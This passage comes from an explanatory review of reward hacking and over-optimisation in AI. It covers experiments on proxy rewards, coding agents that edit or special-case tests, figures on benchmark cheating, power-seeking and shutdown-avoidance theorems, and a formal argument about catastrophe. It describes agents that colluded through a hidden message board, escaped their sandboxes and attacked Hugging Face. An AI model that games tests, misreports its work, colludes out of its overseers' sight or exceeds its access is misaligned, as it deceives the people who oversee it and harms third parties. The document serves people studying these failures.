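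The divergence budget should therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats. Beyond that budget, there is no information to guide further optimisation. More data also raises the ceiling slowly, by only about 40 percent when going from 600 comparisons to 300,000. Both figures are calculated from the formula, the second with every answer counted as relevant.

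Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each number of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peak scores. Log M explained 99.0 percent, while M and its square root fitted far worse. For both larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted better than log M when the labels had no noise. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

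The formula gives an upper limit on the gain, so it can show when more optimisation pressure stops being useful but not how much damage that pressure does. It also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other answers, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues have tested it only by selecting or reweighting answers from an existing model, and not yet with human preferences or by training a policy.

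### Sudden drops as agents become more capable

While the experiments with language models mostly varied the optimisation pressure and the proxy, Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability. They trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings: controlling cars on a highway, setting social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these settings. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced a consideration with a different one, and one measured only part of the road. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and in some tests by training them for longer, letting them act more precisely or giving them better observations.

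True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at some network size. In one traffic task, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars smoothly, but networks beyond a certain size learned to stop them on the ramp. Average speed rose because highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, but the cars on the ramp never finished their commutes.

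A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to expect this abrupt drop. Such drops are therefore more worrying than the smooth curves for language models, which developers can at least extrapolate. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

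A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent the harm. Of the pairs checked, only the merging task with average speed as the proxy had a negative correlation. Pairs with very high correlations, however, showed no hacking.

Two of the five drops are less convincing because they depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the COVID simulation, larger networks brought in restrictions earlier and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because imposing restrictions before the public sees signs of infection is politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which counted as a failure for a patient whose true objective was to keep costs low. Some people would prefer the larger network's policy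 in both cases.

Four proxies caused no drop in true performance as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points. Capability helped because the proxy and the true objective required the same skill. However, longer training lowered true performance under another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement.

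These results seem to conflict with the finding that a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, but the experiments differed. Gao and colleagues compared two models at equal distances from their starting points. Pan and colleagues did not limit how far training moved each network, so a larger network could reach policies that a smaller one never found. If that explains the difference, limiting the distance from the starting policy might protect against some of the effects of capability.

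### Coding agents and impossible tests

Coding agents are a natural place to look for reward hacking because their success is so often measured by automatic tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests on existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. They instructed the agent to put the specification first, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent that follows these instructions fails every task, so any pass means that the agent has violated the specification.

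On problems from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in which one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54 percent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or returned different results for the same input on successive calls. In one case GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, so two incompatible checks both succeeded.

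Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more. Part of this trend comes from the measure, which counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that doesn't try. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were exceptions, as they cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The instructions had a large effect on cheating. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. In the software projects, its cheating rate fell from 54 percent to 9 percent when it had the option to flag a task for a human and quit, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. These figures fit better with a habit of making tests pass, which clear instructions can often override, than with a fixed drive to maximise test scores.

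Training is one plausible reason why models take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was later trained mainly by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

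The rate at which models hack varies so much between tests that a general rate is hard to state. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) ran four models on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench, where they hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, and EvilGenie, where they hacked at most 2 percent. The effect of task difficulty is also unclear. Agents in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tended to hack more on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. One possible reason is that an agent must understand a complicated program before it can fake a result convincingly. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

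#### When cheating distorts a measure of capability

Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a system is. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

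| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

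### Whether newer models hack less

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on successive models. The group, at Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing attempts at coding and other agent benchmarks. They counted a violation only if they could tell from the record how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. Their largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where many violations involved finding the reference solution in a project's version history.

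| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

For both companies, violations rose steeply and then fell steeply. The fall shows that more capable models do not necessarily reward hack more. It also shows how much of the earlier success came from cheating. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. The change in the set of tasks does not explain the drop in violations, since Fable 5 had also cheated on 67 percent of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

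The cause of the improvement is unknown. Luo and colleagues present the rates as descriptive because the models ran under different configurations, including different access to version histories and the internet. They examined only successful attempts, so the rates exclude agents that tried to cheat and failed. The improvement did not extend to another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where violations were rare for Anthropic's models but rose slightly, from 1.5 percent for Fable 5 to 3.0 percent for Fable 5.1.

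Other evidence that newer models behave better is also mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from a test of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic has resolved earlier reports of reward hacking in its recent models. Yet Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the coding company Cursor, which found that the same model looked up existing solutions online in 57 percent of 731 attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely hacked and often won honestly, but a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Thaman found that models that almost never hacked on standard tasks, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, hacked more on harder versions. Better training may therefore suppress shortcuts mainly on tasks that a model can solve honestly.

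A low rate of detected hacking could also mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has become better at hiding it. METR raised this concern about the successors of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, and said that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could make it more worried. Nothing in the results for Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra suggests concealment, but an audit of transcripts cannot rule it out.

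### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, an automatically scored test of hacking skill. In pursuit of a score, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

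In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. One of them decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unsanctioned message board, which the others used to help each other cheat. Within hours they had a method that worked across the evaluation. They wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obviously obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. In their reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details and shared computing resources.

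Like the CoastRunners boat, the agents pursued a score in a way that defeated its purpose, but they also had hacking skills and a way out of their sandboxes. No one had set Hugging Face as a target, so their conduct is also evidence for one part of the catastrophe argument, that a system pursuing a narrow proxy may seek information, access and resources that nobody asked it to seek.

The incident is weaker evidence about catastrophe itself. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and he reports no sign of aims beyond the evaluation. The full report, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype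 that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. A single incident also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a more capable model would have been more or less likely to do the same.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their narrow remit excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. They therefore could not determine how close the incident came to causing greater harm. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A few weeks before the attack, METR had concluded in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that limited capability did more than alignment to constrain the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models.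 METR expected alignment to matter more as capability grows.

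## What generality adds to the danger

A strong chess program searches millions of positions for the best-scoring move, but it poses no danger to anyone outside the game. A protein-folding model, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, can outperform every earlier method, and the worst it can do is get a shape wrong. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo starts by observing that AI has solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people expected to need.

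A chess program is safe because it can only consider chess moves, even though winning at chess has almost nothing to do with what people want from the world. A system that can model people, markets, software and its own evaluation can consider a much wider range of actions. This could make over-optimisation worse by adding ways to get a high score, by applying the proxy in situations its designers never thought about, and by making resources and continued operation useful to the system.

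### More routes to a high score

Suppose a company wants fewer customers to cancel their subscriptions, and gives a system the cancellation rate as its proxy. A narrow program that picks one of five discounts to offer each customer might give away too much money under heavy optimisation, but it can do little else wrong. A general agent with access to the website, the email system and the customer database might find and fix the fault that drives customers away. It might also hide the cancel button, send frightening emails or record cancelled accounts as active.

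In Gans's three-answer example, a more general system would have more answers to choose from. Some of the new answers might be hacks and others good, so generality does not guarantee over-optimisation. But designers would have more answers to check, and would be less likely to know whether the best-scoring one is good or a hack.

A general system can also exploit the evaluation itself. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since such a model may understate its harmful capabilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to work out how their scorer behaved, which a chess program could not do because it has no concept of a test.

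Narrow agents also find unintended ways to earn reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts a case in which an agent was supposed to keep tomatoes watered, and its reward depended on how few dry ones were visible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Generality mostly changes what this behaviour can lead to. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said in Seoul in September that a narrow system usually fails within its task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways (Viet Nam News, 2026).

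A system needs access as well as generality to use the extra routes. The discount program could not use the database password even if it had it. A general model without access could only suggest hiding the cancel button, and a person would have to agree.

### Situations nobody foresaw

A proxy only has to be accurate over the options a system can choose between. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because testing millions of compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

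The same proxy would be harmless in a program that only ranks compounds for laboratory testing. The proxy leaves out consent and human life, but ranking compounds gives no one tumours. The program's designers need to check only that it ranks compounds sensibly, whereas designers of a general system would have to check the proxy against everything the system might do, including things they have not imagined. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem of omitted attributes, and generality increases the number of omitted attributes that the system can affect.

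Unforeseen situations can also expose a badly learned goal. In another experiment Thorstad describes, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and then caused deforestation in new environments. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were abundant. Strictly, these are failures of inner alignment, but they have a similar cause, since training covered only some of the situations the agents later met.

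Thorstad draws a more optimistic lesson from them. Both agents were very simple, and he expects broader training to leave fewer situations in which a system's goals go wrong. A language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Generality therefore has opposing effects on the risk, because a general system meets more kinds of situation but has usually also trained on more kinds. Which effect is larger probably depends on how far its deployment goes beyond its training. An agent that can take actions nobody has taken before is the hardest case, because there is no training data on how those actions turn out.

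### Why almost any goal favours keeping options open

Money, computing power and influence usually help an agent achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and an agent cannot achieve it if someone switches it off. The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that capable agents with very different goals will therefore tend to pursue the same few means. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

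A chess program guards its queen in almost every game because a queen helps with almost any plan. This tendency is harmless in such a narrow system because the only resources it can pursue are pieces and squares. For a general agent, useful resources include passwords, servers, money and people's trust.

#### The theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of part of this idea. They model the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. The agent's actions move it between states, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. They define the power of a state s as

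POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for s, V(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state. The factor in front rescales a sum over time to something like an average per step. Power in this sense is how well the agent could do, on average, across a range of possible goals.

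Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because it gets that one state's reward for ever. If it can move freely between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine such states, its power would be 0.9 (calculated).

The main results apply to any reward function and every way of reshuffling which state gets which reward, so the rewards need not be random. Suppose the options that one action leaves open include a copy of every option that another leaves open. Under some conditions on the layout of the environment, the first action is then optimal for at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions as the second. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns each reward function that favours the smaller set of options into one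 that favours the larger. The smaller set therefore cannot be favoured by more of the reward functions than the larger set.

Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so it is usually not the best choice. If an agent could settle permanently in any one of ten states, including shutdown, and all their rewards differed, shutdown would be the best choice in only a tenth of the reshufflings of those rewards (calculated). The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score. The tendency can also be benign. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break it straight away, because that would reduce the agent's options.

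#### What the theorem leaves open

The results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complicated settings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result about power to policies within a set margin of optimal. A larger gap is that designers try to specify good rewards instead of shuffling them, so the proportion of reshuffled rewards that favour an action need not be the probability that a trained system takes it. Turner and colleagues also only conjecture that keeping options open leads to taking resources from others.

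Thorstad develops the point about reshuffling with a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In the second case, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

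This objection is right that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the world, but it weakens the informal argument less. An agent with a goal in the outside world, such as making paperclips, achieves as little in Dreamland as it does when switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. However, the informal argument requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

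Thorstad also separates what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise have other values that outweigh the usefulness of power. This is a good argument against inferring the behaviour of all capable agents from instrumental convergence alone. It is less reassuring about a system that maximises a single proxy, because if the proxy omits other people's interests, the system has no concern for them to weigh against the usefulness of power.

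Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He uses a more general model, in which an agent can have arbitrary preferences over final outcomes, and finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis. He also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an agent choosing between money and knowledge might gain different abilities from each. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can satisfy whatever goal it has.

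For most systems in use today, instrumental convergence is a reason to look for resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown, but it does not predict how often they will occur.

### Measuring generality apart from capability

Chess programs suggest that generality matters separately from capability, but testing this would require measuring each on its own. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) proposed doing so by plotting an agent's chance of success against the difficulty of the task. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is how steeply the curve drops.

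It may seem odd that a steeper drop means more generality. Consider two agents tested at five levels of difficulty (an illustration with invented numbers):

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3.0 |

Agents A and B are equally capable, but A is more general because it can do every task up to a certain difficulty. B fails at some tasks, even among the easiest. It might, for instance, have learned only some types of task.

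The third factor is control, meaning the agent's control over its own behaviour, not people's control over the agent. An agent has high control if it acts reliably and deliberately. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure this by the entropy of the states the agent visits, where lower entropy means higher control, and count only environments where it is likely to succeed.

In their scenario, an agent must reach a goal on a grid within a fixed number of steps and avoid pits it cannot climb out of. A grid's difficulty is the chance that an agent moving at random would fail. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable, while one that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is specialised. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit.

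Burden and Hernández-Orallo argued for the effect of each factor on risk without measuring it in experiments:

- **Capability.** Incompetent systems are dangerous because they fail at their duties, but people can anticipate many of those failures. As a system becomes more capable than the people overseeing it, they become less able to predict how it will solve a problem or what side effects will follow.
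- **Generality.** A system that handles more tasks takes longer to check. At a fixed level of capability, however, a more general system does worse on hard tasks, which may be the more dangerous ones, and its performance on easy tasks is more predictable.
- **Control.** More control should reduce risk, because an agent that strays less from a successful path is less likely to enter a pit.

The argument about control is weaker than it looks because it covers only grids where the agent usually reaches the goal, and such an agent must already be avoiding most pits. Reliable behaviour is also good only if the objective is good, as Burden and Hernández-Orallo recognise. The CoastRunners boat, for example, varied little in the states it visited because it kept circling the same lagoon.

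Their measure of generality also differs from the usual one. It captures how consistently a system handles tasks of a given difficulty, and they say it does not capture performance across very different kinds of problem. A program that solved every easy chess puzzle and nothing else could score well if the test contained only chess puzzles. The danger from extra routes comes from breadth across domains, which this measure would detect only if the test set included those domains. The framework does show that a more general system need not be more dangerous when capability is fixed, and that a safety claim should specify which factor is changing.

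### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to capability. He argues that this combination makes humans so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale.

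Keep the Future Human's chapter *Engineering the future* grades systems by how many of the three properties they have. Systems with one are the least problematic. Examples are an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (capable but narrow). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and need serious management. Aguirre considers systems with all three inherently uncontrollable. He does not claim that the others are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, and systems with all three to a pet tiger.

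The reasoning behind the scheme is plausible. Autonomy removes the person who might catch a mistake, generality makes it harder to test for every mistake, and intelligence makes a mistaken plan more likely to work.

A robotic mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. If its proxy objective is the area it cuts per battery charge, it may learn to skip awkward corners or run over flower beds. It could injure someone, but it cannot act beyond the garden to raise its score, and its owner can stop it by picking it up.

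A superhuman self-driving car would be autonomous and highly intelligent at driving, but still narrow. If its proxy rewards short journeys and penalises collisions, it might learn that driving aggressively makes cyclists brake, which saves time without the car hitting anything. A manufacturer could install the same policy in a million cars, so one bad proxy could kill many people. The scheme correctly rates this car as riskier than the mower. But the car can't lobby for higher speed limits or falsify accident statistics. Regulators can measure injuries per mile, and the manufacturer can recall the cars.

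A general coding agent is harder to classify. An agent that can write and run any program can act in many more domains than the word "coding" suggests, because a program can send messages, move money or operate machinery. It also has a good deal of autonomy if it is allowed to work overnight on a company's servers. The same model has much less autonomy if it must show a person every change before making it, though its intelligence and generality are unchanged. The scheme therefore works better for classifying deployments than models. Users can increase autonomy in minutes, without any new training.

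The coding agent also shows that the scheme leaves out power. Counting a system's properties without also considering its access is a poor way to estimate how much damage it could do. The count is mainly useful for judging whether people could find and correct a mistake.

### Arguments against focusing on generality

#### Narrow systems can do wide harm

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that attention to AGI distracts from nearer threats. A malicious expert could use a model with strong biological skills to develop a weapon, even if the model were mediocre at everything else. According to the article, because AI progress has been uneven, the first society-wide risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area. The article acknowledges that loss of control does depend on AGI.

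This is a strong objection to treating narrow systems as safe, but a weaker one to the claim that generality worsens over-optimisation. In most of the examples, a person supplies both the harmful goal and the broader plan, and the system may be pursuing its proxy as its designers intended.

Narrow systems might also do wide harm without a malicious user. If the narrow systems used in lending, news feeds and policing all optimised easily measured targets, society could drift away from what people want without any single system planning it. It is doubtful how far this could go. A police force's system might learn to record fewer crimes, but hiding the real crime rate from journalists and surveys for years would take planning across many domains, which a narrow system could not do.

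#### General systems may understand what people mean

A second objection is that crude proxies are a problem mainly for systems that cannot understand instructions. Thorstad put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he describes as far from the best, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure. It answered no, because the point of a cure is to relieve suffering. A general system can work from an ordinary description of what someone wants, so its users may not need to reduce that to a crude number.

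But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence about behaviour under optimisation pressure, because the model gained nothing by choosing the harmful option. The Hugging Face attack is a less reassuring test. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes some of the agents' reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." These agents had recognised the limits of the task and continued anyway. On the other hand, clear instructions sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, which would be hard to explain if understanding made no difference. Generality seems to make it easier to ask a system for good behaviour, but whether the system acts on what it understands still depends on its training.

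#### Narrow metrics may be the real fault

Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, sees recent incidents as failures of control rather than signs that AI is too intelligent. He blames developers for training models on narrow measures, such as user approval and benchmark scores, which reward cheating, flattery and overconfidence. He suspects that each new round of training for a specific task also distorts the model's behaviour on other tasks, though he says nobody can know this for sure.

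His remedy is still similar to the one proposed by people who fear generality. He recommends simpler metrics and domain-specific applications, each with measures calibrated to its task. He argues that if a company trains a model for legal work and uses it for nothing else, optimising the model's score on that work should not cause wider problems.

If bad metrics are the main cause of over-optimisation, better training could make even a very general agent safe. The steep fall in detected cheating on SWE-Bench Pro between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 fits that view, although the cause of the fall is unknown. If generality is itself a problem, better metrics will help with the failures designers know about, but a general agent will still reach situations the metrics do not cover.

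A simpler metric can be just as easy to exploit, as in CoastRunners, but the agent's narrowness limited the damage there. A legal application built on a general model might lack that protection, because the model would still have the skills to write software and persuade people. Its mistakes could extend beyond legal work, depending on what else the application allowed it to do.

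## The argument that a capable enough optimiser causes catastrophe

Over-optimisation has so far produced lost boat races, faked test results and, in the Hugging Face attack, a real security breach. The claim that it could end in catastrophe is much stronger and needs five premises:

1. The objective that designers give a system is misspecified, so it leaves out or distorts some of what they want.
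2. The system pursues that objective, which is fixed and consequentialist. It scores outcomes and is indifferent to the actions that produced them.
3. The system is capable enough to bring about extreme outcomes, far from anything people have experienced.
4. Most extreme outcomes are terrible, including most of those that score well on the objective.
5. Nobody corrects the system or its objective in time.

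Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, quotes an example from Stuart Russell that uses all five. A superintelligent climate control system, given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. Its objective omits human life and measures only the concentration of the gas, however that comes about. The system is able to kill everyone. A thriving world could also have low carbon dioxide, but a world without people is easier to bring about, and the system acts before anyone can switch it off.

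The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. A weak system could not carry out the plan, and a system that refused to kill people would not carry it out however much its score would improve. Operators who noticed the plan early enough could stop it.

The first premise has the most support. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any simplification of the true reward is hackable in their strict sense, and experiments have found over-optimisation in many trained models. The fourth premise has some theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a complete optimiser drives omitted attributes to their minimum, and instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect conflict over resources. The third is a prediction about future systems. Most of the dispute is over the second and fifth.

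Developers have a strong reason to make the second premise true. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts consequentialist objectives with deontological ones, which evaluate actions directly. Training a system to imitate people is deontological in this sense. It is safer, but the system mostly learns to do things that people already know how to do. A designer who wants a cure for cancer and doesn't know how to find one has to reward the cure itself and leave the method to the system.

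### The formal version

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about human preferences a designer would have to give an extremely capable system before it was safe to let it optimise. They measure this information in bits and find that, under their conditions, the amount needed can be enormous.

#### The setting

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a whole history, which for a coding agent might include every future user request, all incoming data and every log from running the code. The true reward function and the proxy each assign a number to every outcome, and the true reward is always between −1 and 1. Neither number depends on how the outcome came about.

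The designer fixes the proxy first, without knowing what the agent will later discover about the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The model represents extreme capability as this complete knowledge of the environment.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a known failure, here by changing the proxy to penalise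 it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

#### Two baselines

To define catastrophe, they compare the agent's results with two baselines.

The first is an *uninformed policy*, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The *contemporary value* is the highest expected true reward that any such policy can achieve, so called because it represents the designer's position before deploying any AI. For the electricity company, it is the value of a grid that people run as usual.

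The second is an *uninformed reward function*, which contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. Suppose the robot is now superintelligent and maximises the output of a random network that turns camera images into scores. It would do everything it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from optimising an uninformed reward function.

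Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is far above it. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any expected performance below it catastrophic. In this model, a robot so incompetent that it falls over is safe, and the danger comes from pursuing the wrong objective with great skill.

This definition of catastrophe is broader than extinction. If a designer set the threshold just below the world's current value, a moderately worse world would count. The definition also uses an average over possible environments and preferences, so an agent could score above the threshold and still carry some risk of disaster.

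#### The theorem

Let v be the safety threshold. Let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward at that baseline, which roughly measures how good an arbitrary outcome is. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 then states that a proxy can keep the agent at or above the threshold only if

bits of information about the true reward ≥ (1/a) × D(v ‖ q),

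where D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability v and one with probability q:

D(v ‖ q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

D is zero when an arbitrary outcome is already as good as the threshold requires. It grows without limit as q approaches zero, but only as fast as the logarithm of 1/q. When q is very small, D is roughly v times the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

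The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The formula includes it because knowing one good outcome is of little use if the agent can't bring it about, so the designer needs a contingency plan.

Suppose someone sends a friend to dinner with a ranked list of restaurants, each of which has a one in ten chance of being open. The friend will try about ten restaurants on average to find an open one, so the list needs roughly ten good restaurants. If the chance is one in a billion, the list needs about a billion good restaurants. The proxy is like the list, in that it ranks every outcome and the agent takes the highest-ranked one it can reach.

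Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows why the two factors multiply. All outcomes are sorted at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, and the agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest within that group. For the agent to do well on average, the top-ranked outcome has to be good across the groups, and making it good in a typical group takes at least D bits. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another. The total number of bits needed is therefore at least D times the number of groups.

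#### Two worked cases

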